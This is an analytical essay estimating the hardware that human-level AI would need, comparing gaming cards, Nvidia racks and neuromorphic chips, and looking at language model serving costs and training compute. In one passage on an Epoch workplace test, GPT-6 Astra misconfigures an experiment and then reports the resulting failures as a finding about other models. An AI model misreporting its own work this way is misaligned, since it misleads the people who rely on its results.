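Nvidia doesn't list prices for its racks. In 2024, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated about $3 million for the GB200 NVL72, the model before the GB300. Gaming cards have public prices, but these have risen steeply. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and in November 2026 TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported one on sale for $7,680. The card is now so scarce that the RTX 5080 is effectively Nvidia's top gaming option, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The RTX 5080 is worse for running an AGI at home than the RTX 4090 of 2022, because it has considerably less memory (16 GB) and reads it slightly more slowly (960 GB a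 second).

### Where the column example fits

The column version needs 16 RTX 4090 cards to read its parameters fast enough, which is just outside the claim's factor of ten. It needs 5 times the memory of an RTX 5090 and 9 times the bandwidth, which is just within that factor. Compared with a GTX 580, it needs about 100 times the memory, 80 times the bandwidth and 20 times the arithmetic speed. The same claim about a 2011 gaming PC would have been wrong by another factor of ten, at least for networks of this size.

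Nine gaming cards also have to exchange data. The traffic between columns could reach 160 GB a second, or about 18 GB a second into each card. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between processors, so the data would have to go through the PC's expansion slots. The fastest slots carry about 60 GB a second, which is enough, but few PCs have nine of them. Splitting the cards among nine PCs on a typical home network would be far too slow, because the network carries only about 0.1 GB a second.

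A server doesn't have this problem. Four copies of the column version would use all the bandwidth of the eight-processor server in the table. A single Rubin processor, one of the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack, has 288 GB of memory and reads 19.2 TB a second, so it could run the column version by itself with a little to spare.

Even older servers might be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight linked A100 processors, a 2020 design, for less than $10 an hour. Eight 80 GB A100s hold 640 GB and read about 16 TB a second, which is what the column version needs.

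The minicolumn version needs 16 TB of memory, which fits in either a GB300 or a Vera Rubin rack. Reading all of it 100 times a second takes the memory bandwidth of 2.8 GB300 racks or 1.1 Vera Rubin racks, so one Vera Rubin rack could run it at about 88% of the intended speed. The arithmetic would use less than 1% of either rack's computing capacity, and traffic between minicolumns would use about 7% of the capacity of the Vera Rubin rack's internal links.

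These counts assume that programs reach the full advertised bandwidth. If they reached only 27% of it, as in the earlier H100 measurement, the minicolumn version would need four to ten racks and the column version four Rubin processors. Skipping silent minicolumns would reduce the bandwidth needed. If only one in six needed updating at each step, one rack of either kind would have more than enough bandwidth, and memory capacity would become the limit.

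### Carlsmith's figure and a count of synapses

Carlsmith's central estimate for Open Philanthropy, 10^15 FLOP/s, covers only arithmetic. Three RTX 4090 cards can do that much at 8 bits, though it takes 12 at 32 bits. A Vera Rubin rack can do more than a thousand times as much at 8 bits. But if a program fetches a byte from memory for every two operations, as the stand-in networks do, it has to read 5 × 10^14 bytes a second, which takes 500 RTX 4090 cards or a little over a third of a Vera Rubin rack. The number of cards needed therefore depends on how often the program can reuse the data it reads.

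A synapse-by-synapse model is instead limited by memory capacity. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it needs 100 TB, or about five racks of either kind. If the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, it needs at most 10^14 bytes a second, which is 7% of one Vera Rubin rack's bandwidth and would leave most of the five racks' bandwidth unused.

| What the machine has to run | RTX 4090 cards | RTX 5090 cards | Eight-processor servers | GB300 racks | Vera Rubin racks | First to run out |
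|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per column | 16 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Bandwidth |
| One network per minicolumn | 1,600 | 890 | 25 | 2.8 | 1.1 | Bandwidth |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, arithmetic only | 3 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.001 | Arithmetic |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, each byte used once | 500 | 280 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Bandwidth |
| 10^14 synapses, one byte each | 4,200 | 3,100 | 43 | 5 | 4.8 | Memory |

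Besides its 20.7 TB of fast memory, a Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. At half a byte per synapse, the whole brain's synapses would take up 50 TB, so they could fit in one rack using the slower memory. Wccftech reported that Nvidia plans a later rack with 150 TB of fast memory, enough for a full byte per synapse.

But a working simulation needs more than a strength for each synapse. Recording where each connection leads takes nearly five more bytes per synapse, which raises the total to about 600 TB, or the fast memory of 29 Vera Rubin racks. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used to simulate 86 billion neurons had about 10,000 TB of memory, equal to the fast memory of 480 of these racks. A brain simulation could fit in one rack only if most of this detail is unnecessary.

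### What the published verdicts measure

Published opinions on the hardware an AGI needs range from a 1982 chip to many racks. They seem less contradictory when you consider what kind of system each person had in mind and how much time programmers would have to improve it.

| Whose verdict | Hardware | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | An Intel 286 chip (1982) | The best program a superintelligence could write |
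| Yudkowsky | A home computer from 1995 | The best program humans could write after a century or more |
| Byrnes, 75% | One RTX 4090 PC | Von Neumann's level at human speed, three years after the method is widely known |
| Byrnes, 85% | One gaming PC on sale in 2033 | The same level at a fifth of human speed or better |
| Cannell | 100 RTX 4090 cards | Reading speed for a model with 10^14 synapses |
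| Metaculus forecasters | 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Parity with humans, five years after the first demonstration |

In a conversation quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could "probably" get human-equivalent intelligence at human speed out of a 286, and that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually managed it on a 1995 home computer. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim. One critic objected that a few operations on every pixel of a video feed would exceed the 286's clock speed. Byrnes added that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspected is too little to store enough knowledge about a complicated world. The column version needs 10,000 times as much memory. Even if humans could write such a program in a hundred or a thousand years, that has no bearing on what hardware the first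 AGI will run on.

Byrnes's 75% is much more relevant, but it is hard to reconcile with the worked example. An RTX 4090 can read 10 GB in a hundredth of a second, enough for about 6,300 one-byte parameters in each column's network. That is below even the forum participant's lower guess of 10,000, though an RTX 5090 could just manage 10,000. The 10 GB total also matches Byrnes's original estimate of what a brain stores, which he later raised. A single card could still be enough if most knowledge is dormant at any moment, because the PC could keep the dormant part in its slower main memory. Byrnes also expects future researchers to have plenty of ways around a memory bottleneck.

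He listed several ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The third was that counting synapses is right after all and an AGI needs 10 to 100 TB of memory. In late 2026 that would mean something like one to five racks, far beyond a gaming PC but not out of reach for a company.

His 85% estimate for 2033 allows a fifth of human speed. At that speed, the column version needs to read only 3.2 TB a second, but it still needs 160 GB of memory. Between the GTX 580 and the RTX 5090, released about 14 years apart, the memory on Nvidia's best gaming card grew 21-fold and its bandwidth ninefold. At the same average rates, a card in 2033 would have about 180 GB and read 6.4 TB a second, which would run the column version at 40% of human speed. That leaves only about 20 GB of spare memory, and the trend may not last. The best gaming card had 24 GB in both 2020 and 2022, and memory has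 grown by only a third since then.

The median forecast on Metaculus's 2019 question about the computing power needed to match a human mind has moved slightly towards Byrnes's limit. It was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s when he wrote, and by late 2025, with 127 forecasters, it was 9.9 × 10^16, about a third as much. That is roughly 300 RTX 4090 cards at 8 bits, or 8% of a Vera Rubin rack. One rack therefore has enough arithmetic speed even for a forecast a thousand times higher than Byrnes's limit.

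The forecast spans a wide range around the median. About a year earlier, when the median was 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the middle half of the forecast on Anthony Aguirre's Metaculus question ran from 3.6 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The low end is roughly the compute of one RTX 4090, and the high end is that of 25 Vera Rubin racks. Forecasters also gave a nearly 5% chance to more than 10^26 FLOP/s, which no collection of racks could supply.

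None of these forecasts covers memory, which is the main limit in most of the comparisons above. The choice of resource can greatly change the estimated price. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) priced a brain's worth of arithmetic at $100,000 or more, communication at $200 million to $7 billion, and disk storage at $300 to $3,000. The price of arithmetic was never the main obstacle. The lowest arithmetic estimate was for about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the same as the column version, and a single $1,599 card now does more than that.

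### Chips that keep memory beside the arithmetic

Neuromorphic (brain-like) chips spread their memory among many small processing units so that numbers don't have to travel far. Cannell expects these chips to overcome the bandwidth limit because their memory can supply numbers about as fast as the processing units can use them.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is a microwave-sized box containing 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips. It has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. Intel gives the system's memory bandwidth as 16,000 TB a second, which is 11 times that of a Vera Rubin rack and ten times what the minicolumn version needs.

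Hala Point's weakness is its limited capacity. If each synapse could store one parameter, the column version's 160 billion parameters would need slightly more than one Hala Point box. Loihi 2 has very little memory per synapse when it holds the maximum number of synapses, so storing a full byte per parameter would probably take several boxes, though they could still share a cabinet. The minicolumn version would need at least 125 boxes, or about 18 cabinets, and a model with 10^14 synapses would need nearly 800 boxes. For anything much bigger than the column version, Nvidia's racks are more compact.

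SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, uses a more flexible design. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processors, so it can run ordinary neural networks as well as spiking ones. A machine in Dresden with about 35,000 of the chips, on some 720 circuit boards, is meant to simulate at least 5 billion neurons, nearly a third of the number in a human cortex. A smaller machine at Sandia National Laboratories has 24 boards and can simulate about 175 million neurons.

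Byrnes doubts that saving energy, the usual argument for brain-like chips, matters much for AGI. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, electricity for a whole Vera Rubin rack, including its share of the cooling, costs $18 an hour.

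## Checking the estimate against AI models that already run

Language models provide a way to test the hardware claim without a theory of the cortex. They already do a good deal of expert work, and some companies publish enough about their models for outsiders to work out what hardware each one needs.

### What running a language model takes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes one token at a time, and each active parameter takes the usual two operations per token:

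FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

The word "active" is there because most large models now use only a few of their experts for each token. The machine still has to hold every expert in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

Memory also has to hold some numbers for every token the model has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. This store grows as the text gets longer, and each user needs a separate one. The parameters are the same for all users, so one read of them can serve many users.

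### The strongest model anyone can download

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It ranked first among large downloadable (open-weight) models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

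Most of the published speed tests are for Kimi K3, released in July. They should be a fair guide to the newer K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more of the trial-and-error training that follows a model's initial training. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and stores most parameters in 4 bits, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

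At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB. The programmer Simon Willison found that the files are a little bigger, at 1.56 TB (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), because some parts of the network are stored at higher precision. Six Blackwell Ultra processors have enough memory to hold the files, and a standard server has eight. The cloud company Spheron has run K3.1 Pro on one such server. Older processors have less memory, so Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* recommends 16 GB200 processors or 32 H200s for one copy. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, but for serving many customers quickly.

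The best open-weight model fits in one server, so it easily meets the second part of the claim if the standard is a server, but not if the standard is a PC. Holding its parameters would take 65 RTX 4090 cards or 49 RTX 5090s, too many for a PC.

### Speed for one user

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running language models, reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 processors in a GB300 rack. That is about 90 English words a second. A trick called speculative decoding raises it to 370. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, so it needs fewer reads of its parameters.

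Without the trick, 118 tokens a second takes 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The 16 processors can do about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so more than 99.9% of their arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Based on the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the 16 chosen experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. Those parameters take just over half a byte each. If the other 55 billion take two bytes each, the machine reads about 136 GB per token. The same assumption gives a total file size of 1.56 TB, which matches what Willison found. At 118 tokens a second, the machine reads 16 TB a second, an eighth of what the 16 processors can read at their peak. Much of the rest of the time probably goes on passing results between processors, because the model has 93 layers and each has to wait for the one before.

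These figures are surprisingly close to those for the column version of the worked example.

| | Kimi K3 with one user | One network per column | One network per minicolumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^15 |
| Memory | 1.56 TB | 0.16 TB | 16 TB |
| Read per second | 16 TB | 16 TB | 1,600 TB |

Some of this match is luck, because 118 tokens a second is what engineers managed on a particular machine, and at half that speed K3 would need half the arithmetic and half the reading. K3 has nothing that corresponds to a column, so it can't show that column-level models would work. But it makes the column version's budget look less absurd, because a system with about the same arithmetic and reading speed, though ten times as much memory, already does useful expert work.

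Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has come to a similar view of what limits these machines. In November 2026 it introduced an index that rates processors on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. By that measure, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

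### How many users share a rack

In a test by the cloud company Lambda, two linked servers with 16 B200 processors handled 32 requests at once and wrote 9.3 tokens a second for each, which is faster than most people read. A rack of 72 processors has room for four groups of 16, or 128 users at that speed. This figure is probably low, because the processors in a GB300 rack are newer and have much faster links.

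Memory limits how many long texts a rack can handle at once, and how fast. K3 can work with about a million tokens of text at a time. Only 24 of its layers store more data as the text grows, and each appears to save about 512 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a full-length text takes about 13 GB. If a whole GB300 rack ran one copy of the model, it would have about 18 TB left, enough for about 1,400 such texts. With its memory full, the rack could read through all of it at most 29 times a second, so each user would get at most 29 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

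A reasonable guess is therefore that one rack could run a few hundred long jobs at once, or many more short chats. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens a second for each GB300 processor, with every user getting 50. Dividing the first number by the second would greatly exaggerate the number of users, because the total seems to include the text that the model reads as well as what it writes, and agents read far more than they write.

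### The leading closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. There is some indirect evidence from test scores. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

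That comparison probably makes K3.1 Pro look better than it is. Agent Arena ranks models by signs of success and failure in real users' sessions, such as complaints and corrections. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the best open models lag the best closed ones by about four months on average. If that lag holds, a model that fits in a server will probably match today's closed models, at least on tests, by the spring of 2027, so the size of those closed models hardly matters for the hardware question.

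### How quickly abilities reach a gaming PC

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the scores of the leading AI models with those of the best open models small enough to fit on a single gaming card. It concluded that the open models reached a given level of ability less than a year after the leading models. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the finding, the comparison used four measures: two sets of exam questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), a composite index from Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The lag was about seven months for the RTX 5090, which Epoch assumed could run models of up to 40 billion parameters.

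The card's price has roughly tripled since then, so the abilities have become cheaper to run while the machine has become dearer to buy.

Newer results suggest that the trend continued into 2026. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) pointed out that this was one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, Qwen's parameters take up 13.5 GB, so the model fits on an RTX 4090 with room to spare. An RTX 5090 could read all of them about 130 times a second, which would let one person at home use the model at roughly the speed K3 reaches on 16 data-centre processors.

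This lends some support to Byrnes's low estimates of memory. In 2023 he guessed that someone could compress GPT-3 to 100 GB with little loss. Three years later, a model a seventh of that size is far better than GPT-3 at reasoning and programming, though it may well be worse at recalling obscure facts.

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to express this kind of progress as a law. They first trained a family of reference models to find out how test scores rise with size. They then defined any other model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores, divided by the number the model has. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a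 twelvefold increase per year.

At that rate, a model as good as K3.1 Pro would fit on an RTX 5090 in about a year and a half, since its files would have to be 49 times smaller than K3.1 Pro's. This extrapolates from small models to one of the largest, and the doubling may not continue. Prices have been falling at a similar pace, though. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so it doesn't directly measure how much the models shrank.

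### Whether tests flatter small models

All of these measurements depend on test scores, and Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular tests. A developer can raise a small model's score by training it on thousands of problems like those in a well-known test, but the model may be no better at tasks that no test covers. A big model has more room for the obscure facts and rarely used skills that real work calls for, and a test with a few hundred questions will miss most of them. Epoch concluded that the real lag may be "somewhat longer" than seven months.

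Customer spending is a useful check. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, compares K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a fifth as many parameters. Reading a million tokens and writing another million costs $12 with K3.1 Pro and $0.75 with the DeepSeek model at off-peak times. Their scores on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index are fairly close, at 341 and 324. Yet Moonshot, which makes K3.1 Pro, had sales running at more than $1 billion a year in August, when its models cost even more. Some of those customers may be paying out of habit, but it seems unlikely that so many would pay that premium if the index measured everything they wanted.

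So AI abilities probably reach a gaming PC within a year or two. The seven-month figure is for passing tests.

### What the models can do, and where they fail

The best models now handle long technical jobs. Mozilla reports that closed models can do software tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks. In one of Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking from an anatomical model with 402 muscles. It ran experiments, diagnosed failures and revised the controller over 167 rounds of work and 420 reviews. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, but by the end it could walk for 11.2 seconds.

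That is impressive engineering, but 11.2 seconds is short. Tests of ordinary office work show similarly mixed results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards they apply to a colleague. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers stress that a task with 65% of its requirements met has failed, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

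Some of the mistakes would embarrass a careful junior researcher. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about what those models can do. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 packed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. The models generally did well on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to use judgment or infer an unwritten standard from examples. But they had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

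Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newest models, and none of the six met the standard. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where most people would have expected it to be strong.

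The plainest reading of "human-level" is able to do the whole job of a competent professional, and the models can't do that yet. They do reach that level on many individual tasks, including some that few people can do. The open models do so on hardware that fits in a server, while the size of the machines running the closed models is unknown.

### What one task costs

A hard task takes more hardware than a single user's share of a server suggests. Models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may work for an hour or more. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, on which it scores 72.6%. Long reasoning takes more time on the machine but doesn't require a bigger one. A team of agents on one task does, because they all work at once, though they can share reads of the parameters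 just as separate users do. At Lambda's rate of 32 requests per 16 processors, a team of 128 agents would occupy nearly a whole rack.

Whether this is worth it depends on what a person would cost. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for an hour would write 180,000 tokens, which cost $1.80. If it also takes 100 steps in that hour and rereads 200,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier work at each step, it would read 20 million tokens, which cost $40 at the full price.

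In practice, most of that text is the same at every step, so the machine can reuse what it stored at the previous step. When the cloud company CoreWeave tested K3 on agents' work, it reused 95% of the text this way. Moonshot charged a tenth of its normal K3 price for reused text. With the same discount, the reading costs $5.80 and the full hour costs $7.60.

A task that would keep a professional busy for eight hours at $60 an hour would cost $480. Suppose the agent takes an hour per attempt and a person needs an hour to check each one. If half the attempts are good enough, the agent needs two on average.

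| Who does the task | Machine cost per attempt | Checking cost per attempt | Cost per acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional | none | none | $480 |
| One agent | $7.60 | $60 | $135 |
| Ten agents | $76 | $60 | $272 |
| A hundred agents | $760 | $60 | $1,640 |

All the table's assumptions except the prices are invented, and a larger team would presumably succeed more often than a single agent. Still, two conclusions would probably hold with better numbers. With one agent, nearly all the money goes to the person who checks the work, so greater reliability would save far more than cheaper hardware. With a hundred agents, the machine becomes the main expense, and the team is a worse buy than the professional unless it can do something the professional can't. Kan and colleagues make a similar point about Fable 5.2, which they think is already too expensive for many tasks.

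### Whether something expensive is missing

An optimist can conclude from this evidence that the hardware question is nearly settled. A model running on one server does hours of expert work at a time, equally good models keep getting smaller, and the remaining mistakes look like poor judgment. A company could already give GPT-6 Astra more time or more helpers, but the model still might not notice that it had set a limit too low. Better training might fix that without adding hardware to run the model, though it could raise the cost of training.

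A sceptic would answer that the models lack some ability that people have, and that nobody can estimate the hardware needed for something that hasn't been invented. The most obvious candidate is lasting learning on the job. An employee who has learned what kind of charts Epoch likes still knows it a year later, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. The model can keep notes and look at up to a million tokens of them at a time, but that isn't obviously the same as having learned a trade. Byrnes, who was otherwise very optimistic about hardware, also thought that a real AGI would have to keep learning.

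If each copy of a model like K3 learned from its own work, the copies could no longer share one set of parameters. By a rough estimate, a GB300 rack that now serves hundreds of users would then hold nine separate copies, each using eight processors.

Ordinary training methods would need even more memory. They usually store each parameter at two bytes or more, along with a correction to it and a running average of past corrections. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that comes to about 17 TB, which is most of a rack's memory for a single learner. To use much less memory, engineers can freeze the main network and train a small set of extra parameters, often less than 1% of the total. This adds very little hardware, and hundreds of learners could still share the rest of the model. It works well for teaching a model a style or a narrow skill, but nobody has shown that the extra parameters can hold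 what a person learns in a year at work.

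## Estimating the computing needed for training

A language model that runs on a single server usually takes thousands of processors to train. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Running a model for one person means processing one stream of text, whereas training means processing everything the model learns from. Each token also takes about three times as much calculation in training, because the machine has to make a prediction and then work backwards through the network to find a correction for every active parameter:

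training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

People learn from far less data than language models do. Some forecasters therefore ignore this formula and base their estimates on the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up.

### The lifetime anchor

Forecasters call that quantity the lifetime anchor:

lifetime FLOP = the brain's FLOP/s × seconds spent growing up

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. Any error in the estimate for the brain changes the total by the same factor, so Byrnes's limit of 10^14 FLOP/s makes the total ten times smaller and 10^17 FLOP/s makes it a hundred times larger.

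Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the lifetime anchor in a 2020 draft report on when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive. She allowed 30 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP, and put the cost at about $10 million in 2019. It would cost less now. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an H800 processor costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and uses 15 to 35% of its capacity for useful arithmetic during initial training. On those assumptions, 20 years at 10^15 FLOP/s costs $0.8 million to $3.5 million.

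Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight in her forecast. One reason was that some company would probably have succeeded already if so little computing were enough. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had used 10^23 FLOP by 2019. Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered.

Cotra's objection has grown stronger since then. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 800 times the lifetime anchor, yet language models still can't do a professional's whole job. Byrnes can still answer that the right algorithm is missing, but if that explains every failure, no failure can be evidence that the anchor is too low.

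Cotra also multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, reasoning that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. In one comparison she used, the inventions took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. Byrnes thinks the multiplier counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's work into the arithmetic a computer would need.

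Byrnes expects the right multiplier to be well below 1 once programmers have had a few years to improve the program, for the same reason that a laptop multiplies numbers faster directly than by simulating a pocket calculator.

Cotra's other, stronger argument for the multiplier is that existing AI models need orders of magnitude more data than a person takes in. Byrnes replies that a brain-like algorithm would learn about as efficiently as a brain. That is true almost by definition, but it means the lifetime anchor applies only if the builder has worked out how the brain learns, as well as what its columns do.

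### Training time on one rack

A GB300 rack does 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, the precision developers commonly use for training. The newer Vera Rubin rack does 2.88 × 10^17, according to Nvidia. The table assumes that 40% of this capacity is used for useful arithmetic, which is slightly above Denain and Wu's range. At 20%, all the times in the table would double.

| Calculation | Total FLOP | One GB300 rack | One Vera Rubin rack |
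|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10^22 | 10 days | 6 days |
| 20 years at 10^15 FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10^23 | 100 days | 63 days |
| 20 years at 10^17 FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10^25 | 28 years | 17 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 220 years | 138 years |
| 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s, with Cotra's multiplier | 10^27 | 440 years | 275 years |

Training at 8 bits could cut the 63 days to about 15, if the learning algorithm tolerated the lower precision.

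The longest times in the table are theoretical, because a 17-year run started today would finish after one started a few years later on faster chips. Epoch AI used this reasoning, along with trends in algorithms and budgets, to estimate that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. In nine months a Vera Rubin rack can do about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

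Grok 4 came out in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. The largest training run of late 2026 may therefore use several times 10^27 FLOP, though companies seldom publish the figure. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 processors.

### What memory does to these times

All the times above depend on the processors getting their data fast enough. Developers of language models arrange this by training on many texts at once, so that the machine uses each parameter many times per read from memory. A machine that learned from a single stream of experience, as a child does, would spend most of its time waiting for memory.

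In the worked example, learning roughly doubles the column version's arithmetic to 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Twenty years of experience therefore takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which a Vera Rubin rack could do in four days if arithmetic were the only limit. But the column version also has to read 16 TB of parameters for every second of experience. The rack reads 1,400 TB a second, so it can run a single learner at no more than 87 times human speed, and 20 years would take at least 83 days. If storing the changed parameters doubled the memory traffic, it would take five and a half months.

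The minicolumn version would take much longer to train. One rack runs it at slightly less than human speed, so training it to the equivalent of a human adult would take at least 23 years.

A builder could get round this by running many copies of the system, each with different experiences. All the copies would use the same parameters, and after each step the program would average their corrections and apply the result to every copy. The hardware would then need to read the parameters from memory only once per step for all the copies. Language models learn in much this way, but it is unclear whether a brain-like system could. Forty copies that each run for six months would have 20 years of experience between them, but no single copy would have gone from counting to algebra to engineering, so the lessons would have to build on one another through the averaged parameters alone.

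Training also takes more memory than running the model. Ordinary training methods need about six bytes per parameter, so the column version needs about 1 TB, which still fits in one server. The minicolumn version needs 96 TB, the memory of nearly five Vera Rubin racks.

Cannell reached a similar total by a different method. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports his view that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics processors, because of the memory needed rather than the arithmetic. If each held 80 GB, together they would hold 80 TB, as much as four Vera Rubin racks. Byrnes expects training to need far less, for the same reason he expects an AGI to need little memory to run.

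Cannell has also estimated the total computation used in learning by multiplying the operations a brain or an AI system performs per second by the time it spends learning. He called this total cumulative optimization power and put it at about 10^17 operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human. He argued that it predicts how capable a system will be among efficient designs. In 2022 he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

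One Vera Rubin rack could do 10^25 operations in under three years, and the four racks needed to meet Cannell's memory requirement could do them in about eight months. However, Grok 4's training used 50 times as many operations without producing a human-level AGI. This doesn't refute Cannell, who said that new algorithms might be necessary, but it suggests that the number of training operations is a weak guide to ability once it passes the human level. The evidence for his rule is also weak, because it depends on judging whether a program that plays *Minecraft* is more intelligent than a cat.

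### Why a person seems so cheap to train

Byrnes's ratio of 20 for a person and Karnofsky's ratio of several hundred million for AI both compare the computing used in training with the computing used in one year of work. Karnofsky's calculation appears in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that a human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run, using rounded figures based on Cotra's report. The computing used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

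No AI system has had anything like 10^30 FLOP of training, so it is worth working out the ratio for something closer to current practice. For a language model, the number of parameters cancels out:

ratio = 3 × training tokens / tokens processed in a year of work

Nvidia illustrates the Vera Rubin rack's speed with a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Running without interruption at five tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, the model would process 158 million tokens in a year. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so training it would take about 2 million times as much computation as running it for a year. This estimate leaves out the trial-and-error training that follows, which can be substantial.

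Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. This points to a similar figure. If training takes three months, a million copies could do between 2.5 and 25 million years of human-speed work in the same time.

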